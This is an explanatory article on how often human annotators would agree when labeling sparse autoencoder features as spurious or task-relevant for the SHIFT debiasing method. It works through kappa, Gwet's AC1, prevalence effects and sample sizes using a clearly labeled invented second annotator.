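# Agreement between human annotators who label sparse autoencoder features as spurious or task-relevant

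## What annotators are asked to decide

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train to split the internal activity of a larger network into many separate features, which they hope people can interpret. One proposed use is to repair classifiers. A person reviews the features behind a classifier's decisions, marks the ones unrelated to its task, and removes them. The repair depends on that person's judgment, and a second person might have marked different features. No published study of SAE features appears to report how often two people agree on this label, so any estimate has to rely on studies of similar judgments and on inference.

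### SAE features and dashboards

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes, at every layer, a long list of numbers for each token: its activations. Single numbers in that list, the neurons, rarely have one clear meaning. Many are polysemantic, which means that they respond to several unrelated things. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, whose labels are the best-known example of the kind at issue here, therefore work with SAE features instead. An SAE rewrites the activations $x$ as a sum:

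$$x = f_1(x)\,v_1 + f_2(x)\,v_2 + \dots + b + \epsilon(x)$$

Each $v_i$ is a feature, a fixed direction in the space of possible activations. The non-negative number $f_i(x)$ is the strength of that feature on the current token. The constant $b$ is the same for every token, and $\epsilon(x)$ is the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reproduce. Training penalizes both this error and the total feature strength, so nearly all features have zero strength on any one token. The SAEs that Marks and colleagues trained for Pythia-70M, a very small open language model, have 32,768 features each. In the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads from and adds to, an average token activates between 54 and 108 of these features, depending on the layer.

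SAEs are trained without being given meanings for their features, so people interpret each feature afterwards, usually from a dashboard, a page that collects evidence about it. Neuronpedia, an open-source website that hosts dashboards for many models, shows the passages on which a feature is most active, the output tokens it promotes most, and how often it is active. Visitors can also enter their own text and see how the feature activates on it.

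The Neuronpedia page for feature 10635 in a residual-stream SAE of Pythia-70M gives a fair idea of the material. The feature is active on about 0.3% of tokens and promotes "herself", "Elizabeth", "Helen" and "actress", along with the less obvious "hood" and "quarters". GPT-4o-mini wrote the one-line explanation at the top, which describes the feature as responding to references to marriage, especially the word "wife". The promoted tokens suggest something broader, perhaps women in general. Anyone describing this feature must choose between the two readings or combine them.

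### How a classifier picks up a spurious signal

Ordinary training rewards a classifier for using anything that predicts the labels in its training data. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) describes how networks trained this way tend to rely on cues such as the background of a photograph or the presence of certain words, and perform worse on new data where the correlation doesn't hold. Researchers call these cues spurious features, and they call the features that bear on the task itself core features. In the setting that *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) treats as canonical, core features predict the training labels perfectly but are harder to learn than spurious features, which predict the labels imperfectly.

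Annotators label each SAE feature as either task-relevant or spurious. A feature is task-relevant if it carries information that the developers want the classifier to use. It is spurious, or task-irrelevant, if its information predicts the training labels but the developers don't want the classifier to use it. Both definitions depend on what the developers want, which feature dashboards don't show.

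The standard test case is *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019), a dataset of 397,340 online biographies covering 28 occupations. The first sentence of each biography names the person's occupation, and a classifier must predict that occupation from the remaining text alone. In one example, the first sentence introduces Nancy Lee as a registered nurse, and the remaining text begins with "She graduated from Lehigh University" and goes on to mention patient support and diabetes. Unlike the words about patients, "She" has no bearing on the job, but it still helps predict the label whenever one gender dominates an occupation.

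De-Arteaga and colleagues also deleted first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from the biographies. This narrowed the gap between how well their classifiers recognized men and women in the same occupation, but a significant gap remained. Other words evidently carry information about gender, and some of them may also help identify the job. An annotator who looks for gender features in this dataset will find the pronoun features easier to judge than the others.

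### SHIFT, step by step

To make the problem as hard as they could, Marks and colleagues drew an ambiguous set from the biographies that contains only male professors and female nurses. Gender and profession coincide perfectly in this set, so the labels don't determine which of the two a classifier should learn. They also drew a balanced set, with equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses. They used it only for evaluation, except when choosing the layer for one of their two models.

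They then turned Pythia-70M into a classifier by training a linear layer on its activations, using the ambiguous set. On the balanced set, this classifier matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time and the person's profession only 61.9% of the time, so it had mostly learned to detect gender. They got a similar result with Gemma-2-2B, a larger open model from Google.

Their remedy is SHIFT, short for Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming. It starts by searching for the features that matter to the classifier, judged by how much the classifier's loss, $-\log C(y|x)$, would change if a feature's activation were zero. Rerunning the model once per feature would measure this change exactly but take far too long, so Marks and colleagues estimate it from gradients, averaged over ten points between the feature's actual activation and zero. They add up the effects over all the tokens in a biography,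 average over biographies, and keep the features whose effect exceeds a threshold. This left 67 features for Pythia and 46 for Gemma. The length of such a list is partly a matter of convenience, and Marks (2024) calls the cut-off arbitrary in *Discriminating behaviorally identical classifiers*, an earlier walk-through of the Pythia experiment.

The next step, manual inspection, is the only one that needs a human judge. The researchers opened each feature's Neuronpedia page, worked out what the feature seemed to represent, and decided whether it was relevant to telling professors from nurses. They judged 55 of the 67 Pythia features and 43 of the 46 Gemma features to be task-irrelevant, leaving 12 and 3 features, respectively. Before annotation, they had also set aside some Gemma features that are active mainly on the special token marking the beginning of a text. These features can strongly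 affect the output, but the researchers could not interpret them, so they neither labeled nor removed them.

The researchers then ablate every feature on the irrelevant list by setting its activation to zero, so that the model can no longer use it. As an optional last step, they retrain the linear layer on the same ambiguous data, because removing features can also make the classifier worse at using the signal they want to keep. With retraining, the Pythia classifier's accuracy on profession rose to 93.1%.

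Two of the Pythia features are among the easiest to judge. Marks and colleagues removed one, an attention-layer feature that is active on female-related words in biographies of women and promotes words like "husband" and "née". They kept the other, which is active on words related to nursing, including "nurse" and "RN" (registered nurse). Few annotators seem likely to reverse either decision, though Marks and colleagues wrote "probably" in both explanations.

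It is less clear how many of the other 65 are this easy. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a critical follow-up, points out that 10 of the 55 removed features come from the SAE placed directly after the embedding layer, and concludes that the dataset is too simple to be a meaningful test of SHIFT. At that layer the model has only looked up each token, so a feature can only reflect which token is present. This simplicity also makes the features a weak test of annotator agreement, since two people will probably give the same label to a feature that is active on "she" and little else, whether or not they would agree on features that track something more abstract.

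### Describing, rating and judging relevance

The inspection step combines three judgments that are worth keeping separate. An annotator can describe what a feature responds to, rate how interpretable it is (how well any short description fits), or judge whether it is relevant to a given task. Marks and colleagues collected the first two separately, in a crowd exercise where volunteers wrote descriptions and rated interpretability from 0 to 100. They did not ask the volunteers which features a profession classifier should use.

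Annotators can't infer relevance from a high interpretability rating alone. The feature for "husband" and "née" is about as easy to interpret as the one for nursing words, but the two got opposite labels. A very low rating does matter, because the annotator then has nothing to judge. Marks and colleagues had this problem when they tried SHIFT on neurons. One neuron was active at the beginnings and ends of sentences and on tokens in sentences with capital letters or numbers, and they could not tell whether it would contribute more to gender or to profession. They found essentially none of the neurons interpretable and abandoned that comparison.

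So relevance depends only partly on how an annotator describes a feature. If one annotator describes the "wife" feature as being about marriage and another as being about women, both would presumably still call it spurious for a classifier of professions. Two annotators might also write the same description of a feature that is active on words about maternity care, but label it differently. One keeps the feature because maternity care is a field of nursing. The other removes it out of concern that it stands in for gender in the way De-Arteaga and colleagues observed after deleting the pronouns. More time with the dashboard would not settle this, because the annotators disagree about what the classifier should be allowed to use.

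Researchers do not share one idea of this either. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) reviewed 287 machine-learning papers and found that very few define "spurious" in formal causal terms. The others rely on one or more of four working notions:

| A correlation is acceptable if | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| it generalizes to unseen data | 44% |
| it is relevant to the task | 36% |
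| it is not harmful | 28% |
| a human would use it for the same task | 18% |

These notions can give different answers for the same feature. Suppose a company wants to sort biographies from a population in which most nurses are women. A feature for female-associated words would keep predicting "nurse" in new data from that population, so an annotator who cares only about generalization has a reason to keep it. An annotator who thinks about harm to male nurses would remove it. Marks and colleagues object to an unintended signal because nobody intended it, however well it predicts. That position is reasonable, but annotators will apply it only if they are told about it or happen to share it.

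The wording of the question also matters. In the paper, the question is whether a feature is task-irrelevant. In their conference talk, Marks and colleagues describe the same step as removing features that "seem related to gender", and the 2024 walk-through likewise describes the 55 Pythia features as associated with gender. The two questions seem to have had the same answer for those 55, but they can have different answers for other features. A feature that responds to dates is irrelevant to profession and unrelated to gender, so an annotator would remove it only if asked about task relevance. The maternity feature has something to do with both profession and gender. The researchers had also built the ambiguous set themselves and knew to look for gender, an advantage that SHIFT is supposed to do without. An annotator who did not know this would have had to judge relevance from the task alone.

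Later work often replaces the open question about relevance with a narrower one about a named attribute. The benchmark suite SAEBench includes an automated test based on SHIFT, called Spurious Correlation Removal. As *Aligned Training* (2026) describes it, the test ablates the features that encode a known spurious signal, such as gender, and then measures the classifier's accuracy on balanced data. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) uses a language model to make the decision. It studies CLIP, a model that links images and text, and labels 4,096 singular vectors (directions taken from CLIP's weights, with no SAE involved), which is too many to inspect by hand. GPT-5-mini scores from 1 to 5 how strongly the description of each vector relates to "background" or "location", and a score of 3 or more counts as spurious. Two judges who differ by a single point, 2 against 3, therefore give opposite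 labels, and a yes-or-no label hides how close their scores were.

Annotators could also know the task perfectly well and still be unable to apply it. In *Discriminating behaviorally identical classifiers*, Marks describes a classifier that should judge whether statements are true but has instead learned to judge whether smart humans would believe them. Its features might all look like features for truth. Marks expects the inspection step to fail completely in this case, because telling the desired features from the undesired ones could be as hard as the original problem. A smaller version of this difficulty arises even with gender. When asked whether the annotation had relied on general web text as well as the biographies, Marks replied that the ambiguous biographies alone would probably have been enough. However, those biographies could not rule out that a feature is active on female pronouns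 only when the pronoun refers to a nurse. Marks thought that hypothesis a bit crazy, but acknowledged that such alternatives might be harder to dismiss with larger models and subtler behaviors.

Marks and colleagues, who introduced SHIFT, list among their paper's limitations that feature labeling is qualitative and that labels "may vary across annotators" and with the task of interest. Only variation across annotators is disagreement in the ordinary sense. When the task changes, the correct label can change with it. For example, *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025) ablates features across several tasks, including one about the education that professions require, where demographic information is sometimes relevant. The two kinds of variation are easy to confuse in practice, because two annotators who picture the task differently will produce labels that look like plain disagreement.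 Marks and colleagues report one verdict per feature, under a collective "we", and no second set of labels to compare it with.

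## Measuring agreement when most features are labeled spurious

Marks and colleagues labeled 82% of the Pythia features they inspected, and 93% of the Gemma features, as task-irrelevant. Because one label is so common, two people who labeled at random in those proportions would still agree on about 71% of the Pythia features and 88% of the Gemma features. Statisticians have proposed several ways to correct for chance agreement, and these can give very different results when one label dominates. For one set of labels worked through below, one standard coefficient is 0.29 and another is 0.90.

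### Observed agreement and Cohen's kappa

Observed agreement, $p_o$, is the share of features to which two annotators give the same label. It is easy to compute but also easy to misread, because annotators can often agree by chance. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, a University of York teaching text, gives an example in which one pair of observers agrees on 68% of cases and another pair on 80%. Unrelated ratings with the first pair's label frequencies would also match 68% of the time.

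Cohen (1960), in *A Coefficient of Agreement for Nominal Scales*, introduced kappa to correct for this. Suppose annotator A labels a share $a$ of the features spurious and annotator B labels a share $b$ spurious. If their choices were unrelated, both would choose "spurious" for a share $ab$ of the features and both would choose "relevant" for a share $(1-a)(1-b)$. The sum of the two is the agreement expected by chance, $p_e$. Kappa is the agreement above that level, as a fraction of the most there could be:

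$$p_e = ab + (1-a)(1-b), \qquad \kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Kappa is 1 when the annotators agree on everything, 0 when they agree as often as unrelated labels would, and negative when they agree less often than that. Researchers can use kappa without assuming that the annotators were guessing. Menzner and Leidner (2026), in *Multi-Label Agreement*, point out that researchers never observe $p_e$ separately from the data. They derive it from a model of how people would label if they had no real agreement, and different models give different values.

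### A worked example with an invented second annotator

The SHIFT experiments provide one set of labels, so the second annotator in this example is invented. Assume that this person keeps as many features as Marks and colleagues did, 3 of 46 for Gemma and 12 of 67 for Pythia. Assume also that the two sets of kept features share 1 feature for Gemma and 10 for Pythia. These overlaps are arbitrary, so they are not evidence of how well real annotators would agree.

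| | Gemma (46 features) | Pythia (67 features) |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep | 1 | 10 |
| Only the first annotator keeps | 2 | 2 |
| Only the invented annotator keeps | 2 | 2 |
| Both remove | 41 | 53 |
| Observed agreement | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Agreement expected by chance | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.29 | 0.80 |

For Gemma, chance agreement is $(43/46)^2 + (3/46)^2 = 0.878$ and observed agreement is $42/46 = 0.913$, so kappa is $0.035/0.122$, or about 0.29. For Pythia, the same calculation gives $0.234/0.294$, or about 0.80.

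The gap between the kappas is partly justified, even though the annotators disagree about four features in each case and the observed agreement is nearly the same. Two people who each picked three Gemma features at random would share at least one about 19% of the time, so the one feature the annotators share is weak evidence that they apply the same criterion. With 12 random picks each from the Pythia features, two people would share about two on average, but the annotators share ten.

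Kappa is also very coarse when annotators keep so few features. If each keeps exactly three Gemma features, only four results are possible:

| Kept features in common | Observed agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.87 | −0.07 |
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Each additional feature that both annotators keep raises kappa by 0.36. Observed agreement can't fall below 87%, because two annotators who keep three features each can disagree about six at most. Agreement of 87% on such a list therefore means they kept no features in common.

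### The prevalence effect

Some of the difference between Gemma and Pythia would remain even if the annotators were equally good at both. *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (Gwet, 2008) derives a formula that shows how much. Suppose that every feature has a correct label, and that each annotator independently finds it 95% of the time, whether that label is spurious or task-relevant. Observed agreement is then $0.95^2 + 0.05^2 = 0.905$ whatever the mix of features, but kappa is 0.81 if half the features are spurious, 0.71 if 82% are, as in Pythia, and 0.51 if 93% are, as in Gemma.

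The annotators are equally accurate in all three cases. There are just fewer relevant features for them to agree on, while they keep making mistakes at the same rate on the many spurious ones. This dependence on the mix is the prevalence effect, and it means that nobody can compare kappas from two feature lists without knowing how common each label was. (For task relevance, the assumption of a correct label is itself doubtful.)

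Kappa is undefined when both raters give every item the same score, because $p_e$ is then 1 and the formula divides zero by zero. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.00 for two attributes, though its two raters agreed on 13 of 14 models for one and on all 14 for the other. The zero for the attribute with complete agreement can only be a convention. Kappa would also be undefined if two SHIFT annotators both removed every feature on the list, and Gemma, with three features kept out of 46, is close to that case.

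### Gwet's AC1 and the dispute about it

Gwet considers this behavior a defect in kappa and gives an example in which two raters classify 125 people as positive or negative. Both raters label 118 people positive, they disagree about the other 7, and they never both choose negative. They agree on 94.4% of the people, yet Scott's pi, a close relative of kappa that pools the two raters' label frequencies, is −0.03. Gwet finds this result absurd and expects such raters to have high reliability.

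In Gwet's diagnosis, kappa treats every rating as a possible guess, whereas real raters guess only when they are unsure. The alternative coefficient, AC1, starts from that idea. When at least one rater guesses between two labels, the two agree half the time. Nobody knows how often raters guess, so Gwet approximates it by $4p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the average share of features that the two annotators label spurious. This is 1 when the labels split evenly and close to 0 when nearly all are the same. Multiplying by one half gives the chance agreement:

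$$p_e^{\text{AC1}} = 2p(1-p), \qquad \text{AC1} = \frac{p_o - 2p(1-p)}{1 - 2p(1-p)}$$

For the invented Gemma labels, $2p(1-p)$ is 0.122 and AC1 is $0.791/0.878$, or 0.90. AC1 for Pythia is 0.92, so the large gap between the two models almost disappears.

Gwet supports AC1 with a simulation in which 95% of cases were positive and each rater guessed on 5% of cases and classified the rest correctly. Across sample sizes from 20 to 100, kappa was on average 32% to 39% below the true reliability, while AC1 was within 1% of it. When one rater guessed on 20% of cases instead, kappa was 56% to 60% too low and AC1 was about 1% to 2% too low.

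AC1 became popular, particularly in medical research, and reviewers began to criticize researchers who still used kappa. Vach and Gerke (2023) object to this in *Gwet’s AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen’s kappa*. They show that $2p(1-p)$ is the rate at which two unrelated raters with the same label frequencies would *disagree*. This rate shrinks as the labels become more lopsided, so for a fixed observed agreement, AC1 rises as agreement becomes easier to get. They also criticize the simulation because it takes its "true" reliability from the same model of guessing that Gwet used to derive AC1, so AC1 was bound to come closer. In their most telling example, two raters each rate 90% of cases positive and agree on 80% of cases, the lowest agreement those frequencies allow. Kappa is −0.11 and AC1 is 0.76.

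The SHIFT counts are even more lopsided. If the two Gemma annotators had kept no features in common, AC1 would be 0.85. If both had picked their three features at random, it would average 0.86, so the 0.90 in the worked example is barely above the random average.

Kappa is the better main coefficient for SHIFT, where a second annotator is used to find out whether another person would keep the same features. AC1 hardly responds to that, since it stays between 0.85 and 1.00 for every possible overlap in the Gemma example. Gwet does have a point about guessing, because an annotator who removes a feature that is active on "she" and little else is not guessing, and kappa's correction for chance agreement is harsh on a list full of such features. A kappa based on three kept features is also a poor estimate.

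Menzner and Leidner are more neutral. They hold that the two coefficients answer different questions, and recommend that researchers choose the main one in advance and report at least one other as a check. Choosing in advance matters because researchers with skewed labels may be tempted to switch. In *CAVE*, Bhagwatkar, Montariol and colleagues (2025) had three annotators rate how hard it is to spot the oddities in a set of photographs. Most were easy to spot, so the ratings were skewed, and the researchers turned to AC2, the version of AC1 for ordered scales. This gave a much higher figure, 0.76. Skew is a legitimate reason to look at a second coefficient, but the higher figure alone doesn't show how much of the increase comes from the formula.

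### Agreement on the rarer label

Much of this dispute loses its force once researchers report agreement for each label separately. If both annotators keep $k$ features, both remove $r$, and they disagree about $d$, then:

$$P_{\text{keep}} = \frac{2k}{2k + d}, \qquad P_{\text{remove}} = \frac{2r}{2r + d}$$

In the Gemma example, agreement is 0.95 on removals but only 0.33 on kept features, so when one annotator keeps a feature, there is a one-in-three chance that the other keeps it too. The Pythia figures are 0.96 and 0.83. These figures are easier to understand than either coefficient, and they show that the two examples differ mainly on kept features. Calculating agreement separately for each label also makes Gwet's 125 cases look less paradoxical. The two raters never choose "negative" for the same person, so agreement on that rarer label is zero.

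How much weight to give features that both annotators remove depends on what the labels are for. Menzner and Leidner give the example of a drawing that looks like either a rabbit or a duck. People may disagree about which animals they see, but all will agree that there is no horse, so adding more irrelevant animals to the questionnaire raises agreement without making anyone more reliable about rabbits and ducks. However, an engineer who checks an aircraft and leaves a defect box empty has made a decision that matters.

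In SHIFT, the decision to remove a gender feature matters because the classifier would otherwise keep using it. But the cut-off for which features annotators label is arbitrary, and lowering it far enough would add many features that obviously have nothing to do with professions. If researchers had annotators label a whole Pythia dictionary of 32,768 features, observed agreement would probably be close to 1, even if the annotators disagreed about all the difficult cases.

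### More annotators, ordered scores and missing labels

Cohen's kappa covers two annotators who both label every feature. Other designs need other coefficients. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide for researchers who work with language data, sorts them by type of judgment, number of annotators and tolerance for gaps:

| Judgment | Coefficient | Annotators | Allows missing labels |
|---|---|---|---|
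| Spurious or relevant | Cohen's kappa | Two | No |
| Spurious or relevant | Fleiss' kappa | Three or more | No |
| Spurious or relevant | Gwet's AC1 | Two or more | Yes |
| Labels, ordered scores or numbers | Krippendorff's alpha | Two or more | Yes |
| Ordered score, such as 1 to 5 | Weighted kappa | Two | No |
| Numerical rating, such as 0 to 100 | Intraclass correlation | Two or more | Yes |

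Fleiss' kappa starts with the share of annotator pairs who agree on each feature, averaged over all features. It then corrects for chance agreement, which it estimates from the label frequencies pooled across all annotators. Every feature must have the same number of labels.

Krippendorff's alpha counts disagreement instead. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff’s Alpha-Reliability*, divides the disagreement that annotators show, $D_o$, by the amount that chance alone would produce, $D_e$, and subtracts the result from 1:

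$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Alpha works for both yes-or-no labels and scores because researchers choose how to measure the distance between two labels. It also allows for missing labels, which is useful in SHIFT, where Marks and colleagues set aside some Gemma features they could not interpret. If three annotators each set aside different features, alpha can still use every feature that at least two of them labeled.

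Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha are also subject to the prevalence effect. For the invented labels, with two annotators, both round to the same values as Cohen's kappa, 0.29 for Gemma and 0.80 for Pythia.

When annotators give scores, a difference of one point should count for less than a difference of four. *Weighted kappa* (Cohen, 1968) introduced a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near agreement. The penalty can grow in proportion to the difference or with its square, and a report has to state which, because the results differ. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?*, all disagreements about how easy the models are to access were one level apart, and kappa was 0.912 with squared penalties and lower without weights. Weighted kappa suits a 1-to-5 relevance score, but if a cut-off turns the scores into decisions about which features to remove, researchers should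 also compute ordinary kappa on the resulting yes-or-no labels.

The intraclass correlation is meant for numerical ratings, such as the interpretability scores from 0 to 100 that Marks and colleagues collected. It is the share of the variance in the ratings that comes from differences between features, rather than from differences between raters or random error. James distinguishes its forms by how they treat a constant offset between raters and by whether they apply to a single rater or the average of several. If one rater always scores 20 points below another, a *consistency* form ignores the offset, while an *absolute agreement* form counts it as error. Absolute agreement is safer when a fixed cut-off will turn scores into labels. Averages are more reliable than single ratings, so a high value for an average does not show that any one annotator's ratings are dependable.

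When annotators label each feature as either spurious or relevant, the intraclass correlation adds little to Cohen's kappa. *Estimating rater agreement in 2x2 tables* shows that kappa can be interpreted as an intraclass correlation, and that several such coefficients are equivalent in large samples.

### How many features a useful estimate needs

A simple formula for the standard error of kappa treats the chance agreement as known and $n$ features as a random sample:

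$$\text{SE} \approx \frac{1}{1-p_e}\sqrt{\frac{p_o(1-p_o)}{n}}$$

This gives a standard error of 0.10 for Pythia and 0.34 for the Gemma example. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, so the Pythia interval runs from roughly 0.6 to 0.99, while the Gemma interval runs from roughly −0.4 to 0.95 and is too wide to exclude much.

A fuller formula, which Gwet reproduces from earlier work by Fleiss, Cohen and Everitt, gives 0.26 for Gemma and again 0.10 for Pythia. The lower Gemma figure is probably an underestimate. In Gwet's simulation with 95% prevalence and 60 cases, the actual variance of kappa was 0.059, while the formula's estimates averaged 0.038. With 20 cases, the figures were 0.150 and 0.031, and they nearly matched only at 100 cases. Another method, the jackknife, recomputes kappa with each feature left out in turn. It gives 0.37 for the Gemma example, mostly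 because kappa drops from 0.29 to −0.05 without the single feature that both annotators keep.

Turning the simple formula around gives the number of features needed for a chosen precision:

| 95% interval for kappa | Labels as in the Gemma example | Labels as in the Pythia example |
|---|---|---|
| About ±0.2 | 530 features | 65 features |
| About ±0.1 | 2,100 features | 260 features |

The fuller formula lowers the Gemma figures to about 310 and 1,200 and hardly changes the Pythia ones. With either formula, a list like Pythia's is just long enough for a rough estimate, but one like Gemma's is far too short.

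Sample sizes from other fields can be too small here. Cicchetti and Fleiss, in *Comparison of the Null Distributions of Weighted Kappa*, found that weighted kappa needs between 20 and 100 cases, depending on the number of points on the scale. *Intra and Inter-Rater Variability in the Interpretation of White Blood Cell Scintigraphy*, a study of medical scans, used a published table to set a sample size of 59 for a test against a kappa of 0.50. With labels like those in the Gemma example, kappa would still have a standard error of about 0.30 with 59 features.

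Researchers could get more features by pooling the lists from several classifiers. They could also oversample features that look relevant, so that annotators have more to keep. Oversampling would make the agreement estimate more precise, but because of the prevalence effect, the estimate would describe the new mix. To learn about agreement on an ordinary SHIFT list, researchers would have to weight the features back to their original proportions.

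The interval is for claims about features beyond these 46, such as those behind the next classifier. Gwet's formulas include a factor of $1 - n/N$, where $n$ is the number of items labeled and $N$ is the number in the whole population. If the only question is how far two people agreed on these 46 features, then $n = N$, the factor is zero, and there is no sampling error. Gwet also treats the raters as fixed, so the interval does not cover the possibility that two different people would have agreed more or less.

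### What the verbal bands are worth

Papers often describe a kappa value with a word, and most of those that do use the bands that Landis and Koch (1977) proposed in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*: "poor" up to 0, "slight" up to 0.20, "fair" up to 0.40, "moderate" up to 0.60, "substantial" up to 0.80, and "almost perfect" above that. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged the divisions were arbitrary but recommended them as a useful guideline.

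These verbal bands are close to useless for SHIFT labels. The annotators who are right 95% of the time would have "almost perfect" agreement on an evenly mixed list, "substantial" agreement at Pythia's prevalence and "moderate" agreement at Gemma's. In the Gemma example, a second shared feature would raise the result from "fair" directly to "substantial", and the interval overlaps every band in the scheme.

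Applying the bands to AC1 is worse. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* and Vach and Gerke both advise against it. With AC1, two annotators who kept none of the same features would fall in the "almost perfect" band.

### What to report

The full two-by-two table is the most useful result to publish. It gives the number of features both annotators kept, the number both removed, and the number each kept alone. Readers can use those four counts to compute every coefficient for yes-or-no labels in this section and check whether a high value depends on the removals. With more than two annotators, a table for each pair serves the same purpose.

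The report should also give each annotator's label frequencies, because one annotator may be stricter than another. If one labels 3 features as task-relevant and another labels those 3 and 7 more, they disagree about how strict to be, and clearer instructions might fix that. If each labels 5 as task-relevant and none are the same, they probably disagree about the task itself, which needs a different remedy.

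Researchers should choose the main coefficient before looking at the labels and report it with a 95% interval and the method used to compute that interval. They should also report the number of annotators, the number of labels per feature, and the number of features that anyone set aside as uninterpretable, because dropping the hardest features before computing kappa can make agreement look better than it was.

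## What human rating studies of dictionary features report

Few rating studies of SAE features publish enough data to fill in a two-by-two table of two raters' labels. In most, either one person rated each feature or the researchers reported only average scores. Two studies compared human raters directly and found fairly high agreement, but they asked whether people could recognize a feature's pattern or whether a description of it was plausible. Only one study had two people judge whether features are relevant to a task, and it did so to create training data rather than to repair a classifier.

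### Ratings that leave agreement unknown

Marks and colleagues ran their crowd exercise to find out whether people can interpret SAE features more easily than neurons. They recruited raters from the Slack channel of ARENA, a training program for AI alignment research. For each feature, a rater saw the tokens on which it was most active, the tokens whose probabilities changed most when the researchers ablated it, and a series of example passages. The rater then wrote a description and gave two scores from 0 to 100, one for interpretability and one for semantic complexity. The mean interpretability scores were:

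| | SAE features | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 52.8 | 32.6 |
| Top 30 for a grammar task | 62.3 | 30.2 |
| Top 30 for *Bias in Bios* | 81.5 | 36.0 |

Raters scored the features behind the *Bias in Bios* classifier highest by a wide margin, so SHIFT annotators had unusually clear features to judge in that experiment. The paper's account of the rating exercise doesn't include an agreement figure, the number of raters, or the number of ratings per feature.

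The means set a loose limit on how much raters could have disagreed. If two people had rated every feature, the mean of 81.5 for the *Bias in Bios* features would allow their scores to differ by at most 37 points on average, for example if one always gave 100 and the other always gave 63. The mean of 52.8 for the random features would allow an average difference of up to 94 points. Raters could therefore have disagreed much more about the random features, but the means do not show whether they did.

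Marks and colleagues expected a random sample of people to vary more than their raters, who were machine-learning researchers interested in AI safety. They noticed that many raters made the same kind of mistake, describing a feature's topic and overlooking its grammar. Shared mistakes like this raise agreement without improving the labels.

Some studies could not have measured agreement because of how they assigned features to raters. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) compared a new type of SAE with a standard one by asking people to rate randomly chosen features without knowing which SAE each came from. Raters wrote down an explanation of the feature's behavior if they found one, then marked the feature as interpretable, "Maybe" or uninterpretable. For the model Pythia-2.8B, five raters judged 30 features each, which matches the experiment's total of 150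 features. The numbers for Gemma-7B, with seven raters and 192 features, add up in the same way. Each feature therefore seems to have had a single rater. This is a sensible way to compare two types of SAE on a limited budget because it covers as many features as possible, but measuring agreement would require at least two people to rate the same feature.

The same is true of the feature descriptions that Marks and colleagues wrote themselves and released with their paper. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) reanalyzed 722 of these features, each annotated by an expert author. The annotations average about three words, and only 235 are distinct. The most common, "plural nouns", appears on 101 features, and 82% of the features share their annotation with at least one other.

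A second annotator might well have written "plural nouns" for many of those 101 features too, but that agreement would not show that the two had noticed the same things about any particular feature. Very short descriptions hide differences that could affect a relevance label. Some of these differences seem to have been noticed, since 70 features have a qualifying note, and 39 of those notes contain hedges such as "mostly", "mainly" or "sometimes". The next annotator who reads that a feature is "mostly" about one thing must still decide how much the rest matters.

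### Two studies that compared human raters

In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) avoided written descriptions. They showed a person five short passages, four that activate a feature and one "intruder" that does not, and asked which was the intruder. They highlighted the activating tokens in the four passages and random tokens in the intruder, so that the highlighting alone would not reveal it. A person who sees what the four passages have in common can find the intruder without putting the pattern into words. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

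The two researchers did the human part of the task themselves, on SAEs trained on SmolLM2, a small language model. Across 56 features, human accuracy averaged 65%. It exceeded 80% for a third of the features and fell below 30% for about one in seven. On a set of 40 features, two human labelers' accuracy scores had a correlation of 0.87.

The correlation of 0.87 is evidence that people find the same features easy or hard, but it has weaknesses as a measure of agreement. Each score in the smaller set is based on only three to five questions. If a person has a 65% chance of getting each question right, luck alone gives a four-question score a standard deviation of 24 percentage points. The correlation is surprisingly high for such short tests, unless both people answered the same questions and got the same ones wrong. Correlation also doesn't detect a constant difference between the two labelers'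 scores.

The most detailed agreement figures come from Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*. They built an AI agent that describes what activates a feature, what the feature promotes in the model's output, and how the two are connected. For example, a feature might be active on words about cats and promote "cute" and "lovely", and the connection would be that mentions of cats push the model toward affectionate language. To check the agent's automated scores, two researchers with experience of SAEs independently reviewed its descriptions of 40 features, without seeing the automated scores or each other's ratings.

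The researchers rated the plausibility of each connection from 1 to 5, and a rating of 4 or more counted as a pass. They also classified the relation between a feature's input and output as "Equivalent" (the same concept), "Shift" (different concepts with a supported link) or "Break" (no established link). They agreed much more on the first question than on the second:

| Judgment | Observed agreement | Cohen's kappa |
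|---|---|---|
| Is the description plausible enough to pass? | 92.5% | 0.826 |
| Equivalent, Shift or Break? | 70.0% | 0.576 |

On the full five-point scale, weighted kappa with squared penalties was 0.841. The raters also scored how well the input and output descriptions fit the evidence, but the published agreement statistics don't cover those scores.

With only 40 features, each kappa has a simple standard error of about 0.10, so 0.826 could plausibly be anything from 0.64 to nearly 1, and 0.576 anything from 0.38 to 0.78. The difference between the two is therefore only suggestive. Liu and colleagues picked the 40 features to include low, middle and high automated scores. This is good practice for testing a scoring system, but it gives raters more clear passes and failures than a random sample might, which tends to raise agreement.

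The published figures behind the lower kappa imply that the two researchers would have agreed on about 29% of the features by chance. If both had used the three labels in the same proportions, chance agreement would have been at least 33%. They must therefore have used the labels at different rates, so part of their disagreement was probably about the boundaries between labels.

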